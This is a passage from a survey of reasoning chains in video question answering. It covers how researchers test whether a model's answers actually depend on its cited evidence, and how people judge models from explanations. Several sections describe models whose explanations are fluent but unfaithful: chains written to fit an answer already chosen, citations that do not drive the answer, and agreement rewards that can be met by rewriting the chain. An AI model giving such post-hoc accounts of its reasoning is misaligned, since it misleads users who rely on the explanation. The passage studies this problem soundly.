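This matters more for ordinary video than for CLEVRER, whose objects have only a few shapes, colours and materials. ViperGPT, which writes programs that call vision models, scored 60.0% on NExT-QA in the results that Ma and colleagues collected, far below the four models they tested without a graph. ViperGPT used older vision models, so the difference can't be attributed to its use of programs alone.

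### Splitting an answer into statements

Entailment trees use sentences instead of a fixed set of operations. A statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A system breaks a proposed answer into simpler statements that together entail it, then looks for evidence for each one. TV-TREES, which Sanders and colleagues built for questions about television clips, applies this to dialogue and pictures. It doesn't build a scene graph, but its trees, like chains over scene graphs, are meant to connect an answer to small facts about the clip.

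For each answer option, the language model GPT-3.5 combines the question and the option into a single statement. The system finds the six lines of dialogue that best match the statement. It then rephrases the statement as a question, which leads GPT-3.5 to invent fewer facts when it writes five inferences from those lines. A classifier tests whether any of the inferences entails the statement. GPT-3.5 then checks that the inference is true to the dialogue, and checks the entailment again because the classifier tends to ignore words such as "not".

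If no inference passes, GPT-3.5 splits the statement in two and the system repeats the search for each half. A tree has at most three levels. When the dialogue provides no proof, LLaVA-7B, an image-language model, answers a question form of the statement with "yes", "no" or "not enough information" for each frame. The system accepts the statement if more than 10% of the frames get a "yes". It chooses the answer option for which it can complete a tree.

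The low threshold makes sense because a brief event may be visible in only a few frames, but it also makes the system more likely to accept false statements. An eight-frame clip needs only one "yes", and a 20-frame clip needs three. If LLaVA outputs "yes" for a false statement in 10% of frames, and the errors are independent, the system accepts that statement for a 20-frame clip about 32% of the time. Errors in neighbouring frames are unlikely to be independent, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

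Splitting a statement can also lose part of its meaning. GPT-3.5 might divide "She opens the door after putting down the cup" into "She puts down the cup" and "She opens the door". Both parts are true, but they would also be true if she had opened the door first. Sanders and colleagues have a measure for this problem. They define the information that a statement $x$ adds to a statement $y$ as

$$I(x\mid y)=-\log P(x\mid y)$$

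and require that the original statement $h_0$ add nothing to its two parts, so that $I(h_0\mid h_1,h_2)=0$. If the two orders are equally likely, the probability of the original statement given its parts is 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, one bit of information is missing, and the split fails the test.

In practice, human annotators or GPT-4 judge whether the parts are sufficient, whether each part is relevant, and whether the evidence supports the lowest-level statements. They judge the trees after they are finished, so the search can accept a tree with a faulty split and choose an answer based on it.

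TV-TREES has an advantage over a free-form chain of thought because it selects its answer based on the tree. If LLaVA had answered "no" for a statement with no other support, the tree would have been incomplete. But each verdict comes from a neural network, with no further explanation. LLaVA's verdict that a woman is opening a door might come from recognising the movement, or from the fact that people standing at doors usually open them. In 2025, Liu and colleagues extended entailment trees to commonsense questions about video, and their method also relies on a model to judge whether the video supports each statement.

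### Chains that fit an answer already chosen

A chain can be fluent and consistent with the graph but have no connection to how the model reached its answer. Some training methods produce chains to fit a known result. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score how well a generated video matches its text prompt, which is a different task from VideoQA. The model writes a scene graph, divides the prompt into separate claims and marks each one as supported, partially supported or contradicted.

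To create training examples, the researchers had a larger model write these analyses and kept those that led to the correct score. When an analysis led to the wrong score, they gave the larger model the correct one and asked it to write a new analysis. To limit the risk that the model would then reason backwards from the score, they rejected analyses whose cited evidence didn't support the judgements. For the separate ratings of video quality, they had GPT-4o mini adjust the wording of some explanations to match the target score. These filters can make the examples more consistent, but a good explanation written after the score was known would also cite evidence consistent with it.

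The cup-and-door clip shows that a reader can't tell from a chain's text alone whether the chain produced the answer. Given an accurate scene graph, the model from the original example could write almost the same chain as the program above, citing frame 4 and then frames 5–6. The program can't answer without frame 4, but the model's answer never depended on it.

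## Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning chain

When a video language model writes a reasoning chain, information can travel from the clip to the answer by two routes. The model can take the answer from the text it has just written, or it can answer directly from the frames, which are still part of its input. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Drifts*, write the process as a product:

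$$p(c,a\mid q,v)=p(c\mid q,v)\;p(a\mid c,q,v)$$

Here $v$ is the video, $q$ the question, $c$ the chain and $a$ the answer. The first factor describes how the model writes the chain, and the second describes how it answers given the chain. Because the second factor contains $v$ as well as $c$, a chain can be accurate and still have no influence on the answer. An experimenter can leave out the chain, change the video or change the chain's text, and each tests a different part of the product.

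### Chains that drift away from the video

Luo and colleagues began by asking several models the same questions twice, once requesting a direct answer and once instructing them to reason step by step before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the study's ten benchmarks for an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Qwen, direct | Qwen, with chain | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with chain |
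|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench (short clips) | 63.6 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| Video-MME (general) | 59.2 | 54.7 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| Video-MMMU (knowledge) | 47.3 | 47.8 | 56.7 | 65.0 |
| MMVU (knowledge) | 64.2 | 60.5 | 75.5 | 78.9 |
| VideoHallucer (false details) | 51.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| EventHallusion (false events) | 64.5 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| VSI-Bench (space) | 32.3 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 45.3 |
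| TempCompass (time) | 73.7 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| TVBench (time) | 52.2 | 49.9 | 55.1 | 60.9 |
| Vinoground (time) | 14.8 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 23.6 |

Writing a reasoning chain lowered Qwen's accuracy on eight of the ten benchmarks, and its average across all ten fell by 2.4 points. GPT-4o gained 3.8 points on average, although nearly half of that gain came from VSI-Bench. Among MVBench's 20 question types, chains helped with counting movements or actions but hurt accuracy on quick perceptual judgements, such as whether the scene changes.

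Luo and colleagues read the failed chains and found that many were logically sound but started from something that wasn't in the video. For example, in questions about what a person will do next, a model might reason from early events and ignore more recent ones, even though it answered correctly when asked directly. They call this "visual thinking drift".

Their explanation is that each new word depends on both the video and the text so far. As the chain grows, the model attends more and more to its own text, and the influence of the video weakens. An early mistake then becomes a premise for everything that follows. If each step is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently, a chain of $T$ steps is free of errors with probability

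$$(1-\varepsilon)^T\approx 1-T\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, ten steps are all correct about 82% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the model never detects an error and that every error makes the answer wrong. The claim about attention has some independent support, since Kim and colleagues found that their model relied less on the video as its open-ended answer got longer. But Luo and colleagues found that taking the majority answer from 20 chains improved accuracy significantly. If a fixed preference for plausible text caused most of the errors, most of the chains would make the same errors and a vote wouldn't correct them. Many of the errors therefore probably come from chance differences between chains.

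*Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (2025) reports that conventional chains bring limited benefits and require a lot of computation. Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026), in *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, also saw accuracy fall when they tested two Qwen2.5-VL models on samples of 300 and 396 questions from Video-MME. When the models had to give at least five numbered steps, each citing a frame, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 56.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 59.1% to 51.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures count a response as wrong if it doesn't clearly give an option letter. Under a more lenient rule, the losses were 2.3 and 5.8 points. Only the smaller model's loss under the strict rule remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers chose that rule as their main one after seeing the data.

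### The wrong video

A chain that lowers accuracy could be boilerplate that the model would write for almost any clip. Fan and colleagues tested this by replacing the video with another from the same category of question. They measured the overlap between the old and new chains as the number of distinct content words found in both, divided by the number found in either. The overlap was only 0.14 for the larger model and 0.12 for the smaller one, and the chosen option changed on 67% and 60% of the questions, respectively. In one case, the original clip showed two people in Spider-Man costumes drinking tea. When the replacement showed a baseball match, the model described the match and rejected all four options.

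The chains clearly varied with the video, but the overlap score exaggerates how closely they followed its content. Shuffling the frames of the original video lowered the overlap to 0.36 and 0.32, while accuracy fell by only one or two points. A chain's wording can therefore change a lot even when the evidence changes little.

Swapping the video also can't show that the answer came from the chain. A new video affects both factors in the product, so the chain and the answer would both change even if the model ignored its own text. Fan and colleagues also note that a chain can depend strongly on the video without making the answer more accurate.

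### Rewarding chains for visual evidence

To reduce drift, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a Visual Evidence Reward. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, first received each training video and question and listed the visible details that supported an answer. The smaller model then wrote eight responses to each question, and a language model judged whether each response referred to those details. If $r_i$ is the ordinary reward for response $i$, the new reward is

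$$r_i^{\text{evid}}=\begin{cases}r_i+0.3 & \text{if the answer is right and the chain cites the evidence}\\ r_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers first trained the model on written reasoning chains from another project, Video-R1. They then trained it on groups of eight responses, making responses that scored above their group's average more likely.

The finished model, Video-VER, was 4.0 points more accurate on average than the original Qwen model when both wrote reasoning chains, with a gain of 9.0 points on VideoHallucer. Its average gain over the original model's direct answers was only about 1.7 points. In that comparison, Video-VER gained between 0.1 and 0.9 points on five of the ten benchmarks and did slightly worse on Vinoground. Most of the 4.0-point gain therefore recovered accuracy that the original model had lost by writing a chain.

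The comparison with the original model also doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the other training. Video-R1 is a closer comparison because its developers trained it on the same written chains and then used reinforcement learning without the evidence reward. Video-VER beat it by 8.9 points on VideoHallucer and 18.6 on EventHallusion. On five other benchmarks the two models scored within a point of each other, and Video-R1 did better on VSI-Bench. This pattern is consistent with a reward that discourages invented details, although the two models also used different mixtures of data for reinforcement learning.

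A chain with fewer invented details describes the clip more accurately, which is useful to a reader. But the reward doesn't test whether the answer depends on the description. For example, the cup-and-door model's chain would receive the extra 0.3, although the frame it cites for the cup has no effect on that model's answer. Requiring a right answer makes good descriptions and right answers occur together in training, but a model can produce both without using the description to reach the answer.

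### Blacking out what the chain cites

Grounded chains allow a more direct test because they name the evidence. Each line of the chains that Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy studied contains a sub-question, a short answer, a time span, a box around part of the picture and the numbers of any earlier steps it relies on. Their self-citation test runs the model three times:

1. The model receives the original clip, and the experimenter records its answer and every region its chain cites.
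2. The model receives the clip with exactly those regions blacked out.
3. The model receives the clip with boxes of the same sizes blacked out on the same frames, but at random positions.

The third run is a size-matched control. Let $S$ be the set of items that the model got right in the first run. The flip rate is the share of them that become wrong:

$$f_{\text{cited}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{item } i \text{ becomes wrong when the cited boxes are black}\right]$$

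With $f_{\text{control}}$ for the same share under the control, the result of the test is the cite gap:

$$\Delta=f_{\text{cited}}-f_{\text{control}}$$

If a model got 200 items right, and 20 of them became wrong under the cited mask but only 9 under the control, the cite gap would be 10% − 4.5% = 5.5 percentage points. The cited regions come from the model's own output, so the test needs no human annotation. The flip rate under the cited mask is also an upper bound on the gap under any control.

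The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, to write such chains. For CLEVRER, the dataset of simulated collisions, they ran each question's program over the annotated objects and turned its steps into a chain. Running these programs reproduced all 256,449 answers they could check this way. For NExT-QA, which has no annotated boxes, they gave a larger model 16 frames, the question, the options and the right answer, and asked for two to four observations. An object detector then drew a box around whatever each observation named.

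The models first learned to imitate these chains. For half of the training examples, an additional loss penalised the model for giving the right answer after a chain with a corrupted step:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(c,a^*\mid v,q)-\lambda\log\left(1-p(a^*\mid v,q,\tilde c)\right)$$

Here $a^*$ is the right answer, $\tilde c$ is the chain with one intermediate answer changed, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The aim was to make the answer depend on the text of the chain. Some models then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and correctly formatted chains.

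Most questions became yes-or-no items, one for each option. The table pools results over five models for each dataset, except in the last row, which covers two. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Dataset and region blacked out | Correct answers that flip | Flips under the control | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 |
| CLEVRER, annotated evidence | 14.4% | 6.8% | 7.6 |
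| CLEVRER, decisive objects in every frame | 56.3% | 6.7% | 49.5 |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 |
| NExT-QA, named entities in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 |

On CLEVRER, blacking out the cited boxes flipped about twice as many correct answers as the control did. On NExT-QA, the location of the boxes made almost no difference. With the same weights, one model had a cite gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

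A reader who checked only the boxes wouldn't have noticed the small cite gap. For the four models trained on CLEVRER chains, between 76% and 78% of the CLEVRER boxes matched the named object, where a match means an intersection over union of at least 0.5, measured over area. On NExT-QA, 60–62% of the cited boxes matched a detector's boxes, compared with 17–19% of random boxes of the same size. This test is lenient because the detector belongs to the same family as the one that drew the training boxes. When a person inspected 301 cited steps, the box was on the named entity in only 52% of them. But misplaced boxes don't explain the small cite gap, which was still between −0.1 and 1.1 points in the chains where every box matched the detector's.

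### What a size-matched control can hide

Both masks remove the same area at the same times, which largely answers the objection that any black rectangle disturbs the model. But the cited boxes on NExT-QA are large, so a random control box of the same size covered 38–40% of the cited area on average. This overlap could hide a real difference between the masks. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore looked at the items where the two boxes didn't overlap, and found gaps of 0 to 0.6 points, none clearly different from zero.

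CLEVRER has the opposite problem. Its scenes are mostly empty floor, so a random box usually hides no objects, and a positive gap might only show that objects matter more than floor. When the random box landed on another object, the gap remained for the four models trained on CLEVRER chains, at 3.4 to 8.3 points. It almost disappeared for the fifth model, which was trained only on NExT-QA chains and usually drew its boxes in the wrong place on CLEVRER.

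The researchers also checked whether the low figures on NExT-QA came from answers that never depended on the video. When every frame was black, 29% of the correct NExT-QA answers flipped, compared with 48% on CLEVRER. Among the NExT-QA answers that did depend on the video, 4.5% flipped in the cited-box test and 3.9% in the control. On CLEVRER, the figures were 12.4% and 5.7%.

### Hiding the entity in every frame

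The cited boxes on NExT-QA cover about two frames, but a detector found the people and objects they mark in 14 of the 16 frames on average. Similarly, blacking out the door only in frames 5–6 of the cup-and-door clip wouldn't flip the answer, although the model does use the door.

The entity-track test accounts for this by hiding the entities the chain names, not only the regions it cites. For each step of the form "Where is the white dog?", a detector looks for the named entity in all 16 frames, and the test blacks out every detection along with the cited boxes. The control blacks out boxes of the same sizes on the same frames, away from the entities. Hiding the entities raised the flip rate on NExT-QA to 10.2%, against 5.5% for the control. For correct options, the rates were 18.0% and 7.6%, so hiding the entities mostly made the models stop accepting the right option.

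The contrast suggests that the models used the entities but not specifically the moments they cited. Other results also fit this interpretation. When the cited boxes were blacked out, the new chains cited them again in only 14–17% of steps and usually cited another box on the same frame instead. Even under the random mask, which left 96–98% of answers unchanged, the chains for the unchanged answers cited the same box in only 52–55% of steps. A user who looked up the cited box would therefore see one of several boxes the model could have cited for the same answer.

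### Why the training predicts a small gap

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy don't present the NExT-QA result as surprising, because the training did little to make the models rely on the cited boxes. The model that wrote the training chains already had the right answer. In 92 of 100 chains the researchers inspected, it only located and described people or things, without any step about causes. For a question about what a baby does as a dog walks away, such a chain would give the positions of the baby and the dog but not establish what the baby does.

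The training data also paired the same steps with both a correct option, where the answer was "yes", and a wrong option, where the answer was "no", so the steps alone couldn't determine the answer. The additional loss changed the text of a step but not its box, so nothing in the training made the answer depend on the box.

CLEVRER differs in several of these respects at once. Its chains follow the program that produces the answer, and a collision happens at one place and time. The entity-track test shows that repeated evidence accounts for part of the difference between the datasets, but it can't separate the effects of the chain's format from those of its content. Training a model on CLEVRER with NExT-QA-style chains would help separate the two, as would using NExT-QA chains that cite an entity for as long as it is visible.

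Even the positive result on CLEVRER doesn't show that the models answered through their chains, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B without any training depends on the same evidence. Blacking out the annotated regions gave a gap of 6.3 points for that model and 6.2 to 9.4 points for the models that wrote chains. Models trained only for right answers, which wrote no chains, had gaps of 9.7 to 11.9 points. The chains may therefore cite evidence that the models would have used anyway. Training on chains also gave lower accuracy in one comparison, where a model trained on chains from both datasets judged 73.9% of CLEVRER items correctly and one trained on the same questions with bare answers judged 90.6% correctly.

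The test measures whether the cited regions are necessary, and only at the input. The researchers never kept those regions alone to see whether they were sufficient. The evidence comes from one recent preprint about models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and its NExT-QA results concern a single base model. The researchers didn't test any grounded video models released by others.

### Open-o3-Video

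*Open-o3-Video* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller test on a larger grounded model. The model, also called Open-o3-Video, is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that names objects in its reasoning chain and gives a timestamp and a box for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the new training examples, including the questions, answers, boxes and chains. The researchers then used another model to check that each box contained the named object.

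After learning to imitate these examples, the model received rewards for a right answer, the right format and well-placed citations. When the training data marked single moments, a timestamp that was $\Delta t$ seconds from the nearest marked moment earned

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta t^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The value of $\sigma$ shrinks during training. A timestamp one second off would score 0.97 if $\sigma$ were 4 seconds and 0.61 if it were 1 second. Starting with a large $\sigma$ matters because the model gets credit for a box only when its timestamp is close enough. If early timestamps scored almost nothing, the model would have little chance to learn where to draw boxes.

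The training improved the model's answers more reliably than its bounding boxes. On V-STAR, a benchmark that asks what happens, when and where, answer accuracy rose from 33.5% to 61.0%. The average overlap between the model's boxes and the annotated boxes reached 25.4% when the model located the event in time first, and 6.0% when it located the object first. The rewards depend on how well the citations match the annotations, so a model can receive them without using the cited evidence to answer.

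To test whether the citations mattered, Meng and colleagues took 150 questions from Video-MME and removed the two frames closest to each cited timestamp. Accuracy fell from 68.7% (103 correct answers) to 66.0% (99), compared with 68.0% (102) when they removed the same number of frames at random. The three-question difference between the two kinds of removal is too small to rule out chance. The model cited 1.37 timestamps per question on average, so the researchers usually removed only two or three of 64 frames, and similar frames probably remained nearby. They also removed whole frames, so the test doesn't show whether the boxes mattered.

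Meng and colleagues conclude only that the citations capture some informative signals. They also found that when the model produced several responses, weighting the votes by how well the cited evidence held up beat a simple majority vote by 1.2 points on WorldSense and 1.0 on Video-MMMU, two other VideoQA benchmarks. This shows that the citations can help pick out good answers, but they could do this even if they played no part in producing those answers.

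Accuracy alone can't show whether the answer depends on the reasoning chain in other grounded systems either. *VTI-CoT* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on chains in which every step cites an interval of the video. The model scored 65.9% on MVBench, compared with 63.9% for Video-R1. But a language model wrote the training chains from the right answer and descriptions of the intervals. A model that imitates such chains could learn to find relevant intervals, or to write a justification for an answer it can reach without them.

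### Changing the chain's text

Masking the video and letting the model write a new chain can't show whether the answer comes from the chain or directly from the frames. In the invented example below, two models receive the cup-and-door clip and write the same accurate chain, but one takes its answer from the chain and the other ignores the chain and uses the frames. The numbers are the probability each model assigns to "she opens the door".

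| What the model receives | Model that answers from its chain | Model that ignores its chain |
|---|---|---|
| The whole clip, with its own chain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The door hidden in every frame, with a newly written chain | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The door hidden in every frame, with the original chain | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The whole clip, with "she sits down" in the chain | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The masking tests correspond to the second row, where the models behave identically. To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to hold the chain fixed or edit it, and let the model write only the answer.

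If the last step of a chain already contains the answer, changing that step may show only that the model copies the answer. Changing an earlier step tests the reasoning better. In the cup-and-door chain, an experimenter could move the moment when the woman puts down the cup from frame 4 to frame 7. A model that works through the chain should then no longer conclude that she opened the door after putting down the cup.

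Researchers have developed a range of such edits for text-only models. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses seven, including a paraphrase of the whole chain, a faulty step, an invented fact and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic. The paraphrase is a useful control because it changes the wording but keeps the content. If it also changes the answer, a change after a faulty step is weaker evidence that the answer depends on the argument.

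Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, applied this approach to models that answer questions about still images. These models zoom in on parts of the picture while they reason, so their chains contain both text and cropped images. In one test, GPT-4o inserted mistakes into the text. In the other, the researchers replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the picture. They defined the effect of each change as the difference in average accuracy:

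$$\text{text effect}=\operatorname{acc}(\tilde T,V)-\operatorname{acc}(T,V),\qquad \text{visual effect}=\operatorname{acc}(T,\tilde V)-\operatorname{acc}(T,V)$$

Here $T$ is the original text, $V$ the original crops, and a tilde marks the changed version. Wrong text lowered accuracy much more than wrong crops did, and in some cases wrong crops raised it slightly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual part of their chains. The setup may exaggerate this, because the models still had the full image, and the unchanged text could already describe what the original crop had shown. Grounded video chains could still have the same problem, with a cited frame having little effect on the answer. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the crops were sufficient by asking GPT-4o to answer from them alone, and it often couldn't. This test only measures sufficiency for GPT-4o,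 which may need more or less information than the model that chose the crops.

### Suppressed and misleading chains

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran related tests on several open models, including Video-R1. The test questions were about images, so the results show how a video reasoning model handles its own text but not video clips.

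The first test suppressed the chain by filling the reasoning section with a short, empty remark. Video-R1's accuracy changed by less than one point on each of five benchmarks, and on two it rose slightly. On one benchmark, however, the entropy of the answer, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words, rose from 0.26 to 3.05. Writing a chain apparently made the model far more certain without making it noticeably more accurate.

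The researchers then started the chain with a statement that pointed to a wrong answer and let the model continue. Accuracy dropped substantially across the open models, and it partly recovered when they added "But I think" after the false statement. For Video-R1, the two tests together suggest that a chain can change the answer even though the model usually doesn't need one. So a small drop in accuracy when the chain is suppressed doesn't prove that the chain has no influence when present.

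A false caption placed in the question also misled the models. This makes tests that corrupt a chain harder to interpret, because a model that follows a false step may be responding to any confident text in its input. Comparing the effect of the same false statement inside and outside the chain would show whether the chain influences the answer more than other text does.

Commercial models made the same kinds of mistakes but were less affected by misleading text, and they often mentioned that it conflicted with the image. Results from small open models may therefore overstate how easily a misleading chain changes the answers of larger systems. These results also don't show whether a larger system's own chain determines its answers.

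### Whether the steps and the answer agree

A less demanding test checks only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (2022) used this kind of test before video language models commonly wrote reasoning chains. It introduced AGQA-Decomp, which breaks 2.3 million questions about 9,600 videos into simpler ones and arranges them in a graph. The paper defines templates for 21 types of sub-question, 13 rules for combining them and 10 rules for checking that the answers agree.

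For the cup-and-door clip, the main question might be whether the woman opens a door after putting down a cup. If the model answers "yes", it should also answer "yes" when asked separately whether she opens a door and whether she puts down a cup. A "no" to either would be a contradiction that accuracy on the main question doesn't show. It could also suggest which action the model fails to recognise.

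Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence than contradiction. A model that answered "no" to all three questions would be consistent and wrong. The model answers each question separately, so its correct answer about the cup may not affect its answer to the main question. The cup-and-door model could pass the whole test without using the word "after", unless the test included a version with the events reversed.

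Zhao and colleagues used a language model to compare the conclusion of each chain with the final answer in the same response, and counted the response as faithful if the two matched. They acknowledge that this definition of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. When they started the chain with a false statement, many of the correct answers followed a chain that supported a different option. A reader of such a response can at least see that something is wrong. However, the models whose accuracy fell least when they were given misleading text also contradicted their chains most often, even on unaltered questions.

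Further reinforcement learning raised accuracy but made the chains and answers agree less. Zhao and colleagues restored the agreement by rewarding it directly. A model can earn that reward by changing its answer to follow the chain or by changing the chain to fit an answer it would have given anyway, and the agreement score is the same either way.

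## How people judge a model from its explanations

People usually draw conclusions about a model from its explanations, such as how accurate it is or which questions it will get wrong. An accurate explanation can still lead them to the wrong conclusions. The chain for the cup-and-door clip contains only true statements, but a reader would naturally infer from it that the model uses the word "after". If the question were changed to ask what the woman does before putting down the cup, that reader would expect a different answer, but the model might well repeat that she opens the door. To find out whether explanations mislead people in this way, researchers have to let people use the explanations and then test what those people believe about the model.

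### True explanations and borrowed ones

In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) tested how people judge a model from its explanations, using a system that answers yes-or-no queries about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. Each query combines an action, an object and a location from a list of 28 labels, so the task is much narrower than VideoQA.

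A neural network labels each frame separately. A probabilistic model then combines the labels over time and finds the segments most likely to contain the activity. The explanations come from the probabilistic model, so they don't show how the network got its labels from the pixels. Bars under the video mark the relevant segments. For each segment, the screen shows a score for every detected action, object and location, along with the three most likely combinations.

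The researchers recruited 160 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the data of 156. They divided them into four groups:

| Group | System's answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Hidden | None |
| Answer only | Visible | None |
| True explanation | Visible | The system's explanation for this query |
| Borrowed explanation | Visible | The system's explanation for a different query |

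Each participant answered 20 questions with the video available. The researchers fixed the system's accuracy at 16 out of 20 so that every participant would see some errors. They also checked that the borrowed explanations didn't point to anything useful by chance. After each response, the participant saw the correct answer.

The group with true explanations made the fewest errors. The group with borrowed explanations made the most, significantly more than people who had no explanation and even more than those who had no AI. Seeing the system's answers without an explanation didn't significantly reduce errors. Both kinds of explanation made people faster than the answer-only group.

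### Too much trust or too little

The borrowed explanations could have led people to accept the system's wrong answers because they seemed well founded, or to reject its right answers because the explanations made no sense. To distinguish these two kinds of error, Nourani and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of queries on which a participant gave the same answer as the system.

Let $p$ be the share of the system's right answers that a participant accepts, and $q$ the share of its wrong answers. With 16 right answers out of 20, agreement $A$ and the error rate $E$ are

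$$A=0.8p+0.2q,\qquad E=0.8(1-p)+0.2q$$

Someone who accepts everything has an agreement of 100% and an error rate of 20%. Someone who rejects all four wrong answers, but also four of the right ones, has the same error rate with an agreement of only 60%. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$A-E=1.6p-0.8$$

People agreed with the system most when they saw true explanations, less when they saw none and least when they saw borrowed ones. Those who saw borrowed explanations also made more errors than the answer-only group. Together, the lower agreement and additional errors mean that $p$ was lower and that they rejected more right answers, which supports Nourani and colleagues' conclusion that they relied on the system too little. The researchers suggest that these people lost trust in the system, but add that the poor explanations may also have demotivated them.

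The researchers also infer that true explanations helped people recognise the system's mistakes, but the direction of the two results doesn't establish this. More agreement and fewer errors imply that people accepted more of the right answers, but $q$ depends on the sum $A+E$, which could have risen or fallen.

### Estimates and predictions

After the 20 queries, everyone who had seen the system's answers predicted its answers to 20 new queries about new videos and estimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either measure, even though the explanations had clearly changed people's decisions.

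The study's design may have hidden an effect of the explanations. Each participant saw only four wrong answers, which the researchers suspect was too few to learn from. Participants also saw the correct answer after every query, so they could judge the system's accuracy by counting its right and wrong answers, whatever they thought of the explanations. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who saw nonsensical explanations from a simulated image classifier did underestimate its accuracy.

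A borrowed explanation is unfaithful, but it is usually implausible too, because it points to moments that have little to do with the query. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of faithfulness and plausibility. None of the four groups received explanations designed to be plausible but unfaithful, the case that worried Jacovi and Goldberg. People might accept such explanations even if they reject borrowed ones for looking absurd.

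### Meeting strengths or weaknesses first

Early impressions can also shape later judgements, a tendency called anchoring bias. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*. They used a similar system, but participants wrote their own queries to check whether the staff in 30 cooking videos followed a set of kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. For each query, the system sorted the videos into matches and non-matches.

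Four rules involved things the system recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. A ninth rule, always in the middle of the list, checked whether participants were paying attention. Half of the participants started with the system's strengths and half with its weaknesses. In each group, some saw explanations like those in the earlier study and others saw only the videos and the system's sorting. This time the researchers never falsified an explanation. Of 116 students, 110 passed the attention check: 54 who saw explanations and 56 who did not.

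| Measure | Effect of starting with weaknesses | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about the rules | Fewer | No significant effect |
| Estimated accuracy on the system's strengths | Lower (too low) | No significant effect |
| Estimated accuracy on its weaknesses | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Predicting the system's output | No significant effect | No significant effect |
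| Confidence in those predictions | Depended on whether there were explanations | Higher |
| Queries per rule | No significant effect | Fewer |

Students who saw the system's strengths first had a better idea of what it could do but made more mistakes. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated the system, relied more on themselves and made fewer mistakes, and they reported using the explanations less.

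The evidence for over-reliance is indirect, because this study didn't measure how often participants accepted a wrong output. Fatigue could have contributed to the difference in errors, since the students who started with the strengths reached the difficult rules last. The effects were also small. The order of the rules accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors that the other factors didn't explain, and some other results only just reached statistical significance.

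In the prediction test, participants saw four video thumbnails for each of three queries and predicted which ones the system would count as matches. Students with explanations were right 59.9% of the time, and those without were right 60.1% of the time. The researchers describe this as barely better than guessing, though it is too far above 50% to be chance in groups of this size. The students with explanations had learned no more than the others, but they were more confident. The difference in confidence was clearest among those who had seen the system's weaknesses first. For them, explanations seem to have restored confidence without improving predictions.

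Students with explanations also made fewer queries before deciding about each rule. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, a journal article about the same experiment, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) hypothesise that explanations made the students more efficient. The students may equally have stopped checking too soon. Their errors and time on the task didn't differ significantly from those of the other students, so the result doesn't favour either interpretation.

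True explanations reduced errors in 2020 but not in 2021, possibly because the tasks differed. In the first study, a participant had one query and one video, and the highlighted segments often led straight to the evidence. In the second, a participant had to find violations across 30 videos. An explanation of one video does little to help someone notice that the system missed the activity in another. The researchers think participants overlooked many of these misses because the list of non-matching videos was usually longer than the list of matching ones.

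### Raters and causal chains

Written chains have been tested differently. *Causal Chain-Guided Reasoning for Modular and Explainable Causal-Why Video Question Answering* (Parmar, Peh and Fernando, 2026) presents a VideoQA system for "why" questions that also appeared in the preprint *ChainReaction* (2025). One model generates a causal chain from the video. If the question is why the cartoon cat Tom opened his mouth, the chain might be that he wanted to stop the theft of a key, so he decided to bite the key, so he opened his mouth. A second model then receives the chain, the question and the options, but not the video, and picks an answer.

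People compared this system with VILA, a video language model that gave only its answer. Each of the four studies had six participants, none of whom had worked on the project. The first three used 50 questions each.

| Criterion | Preferred the answer alone | Preferred the answer with a chain | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps in understanding the system | 1.33% | 69.33% | 29.33% |
| Whose answer they would trust | 1.33% | 62.67% | 36.00% |
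| Which system they prefer, when both are right | 14.81% | 85.18% | Not an option |

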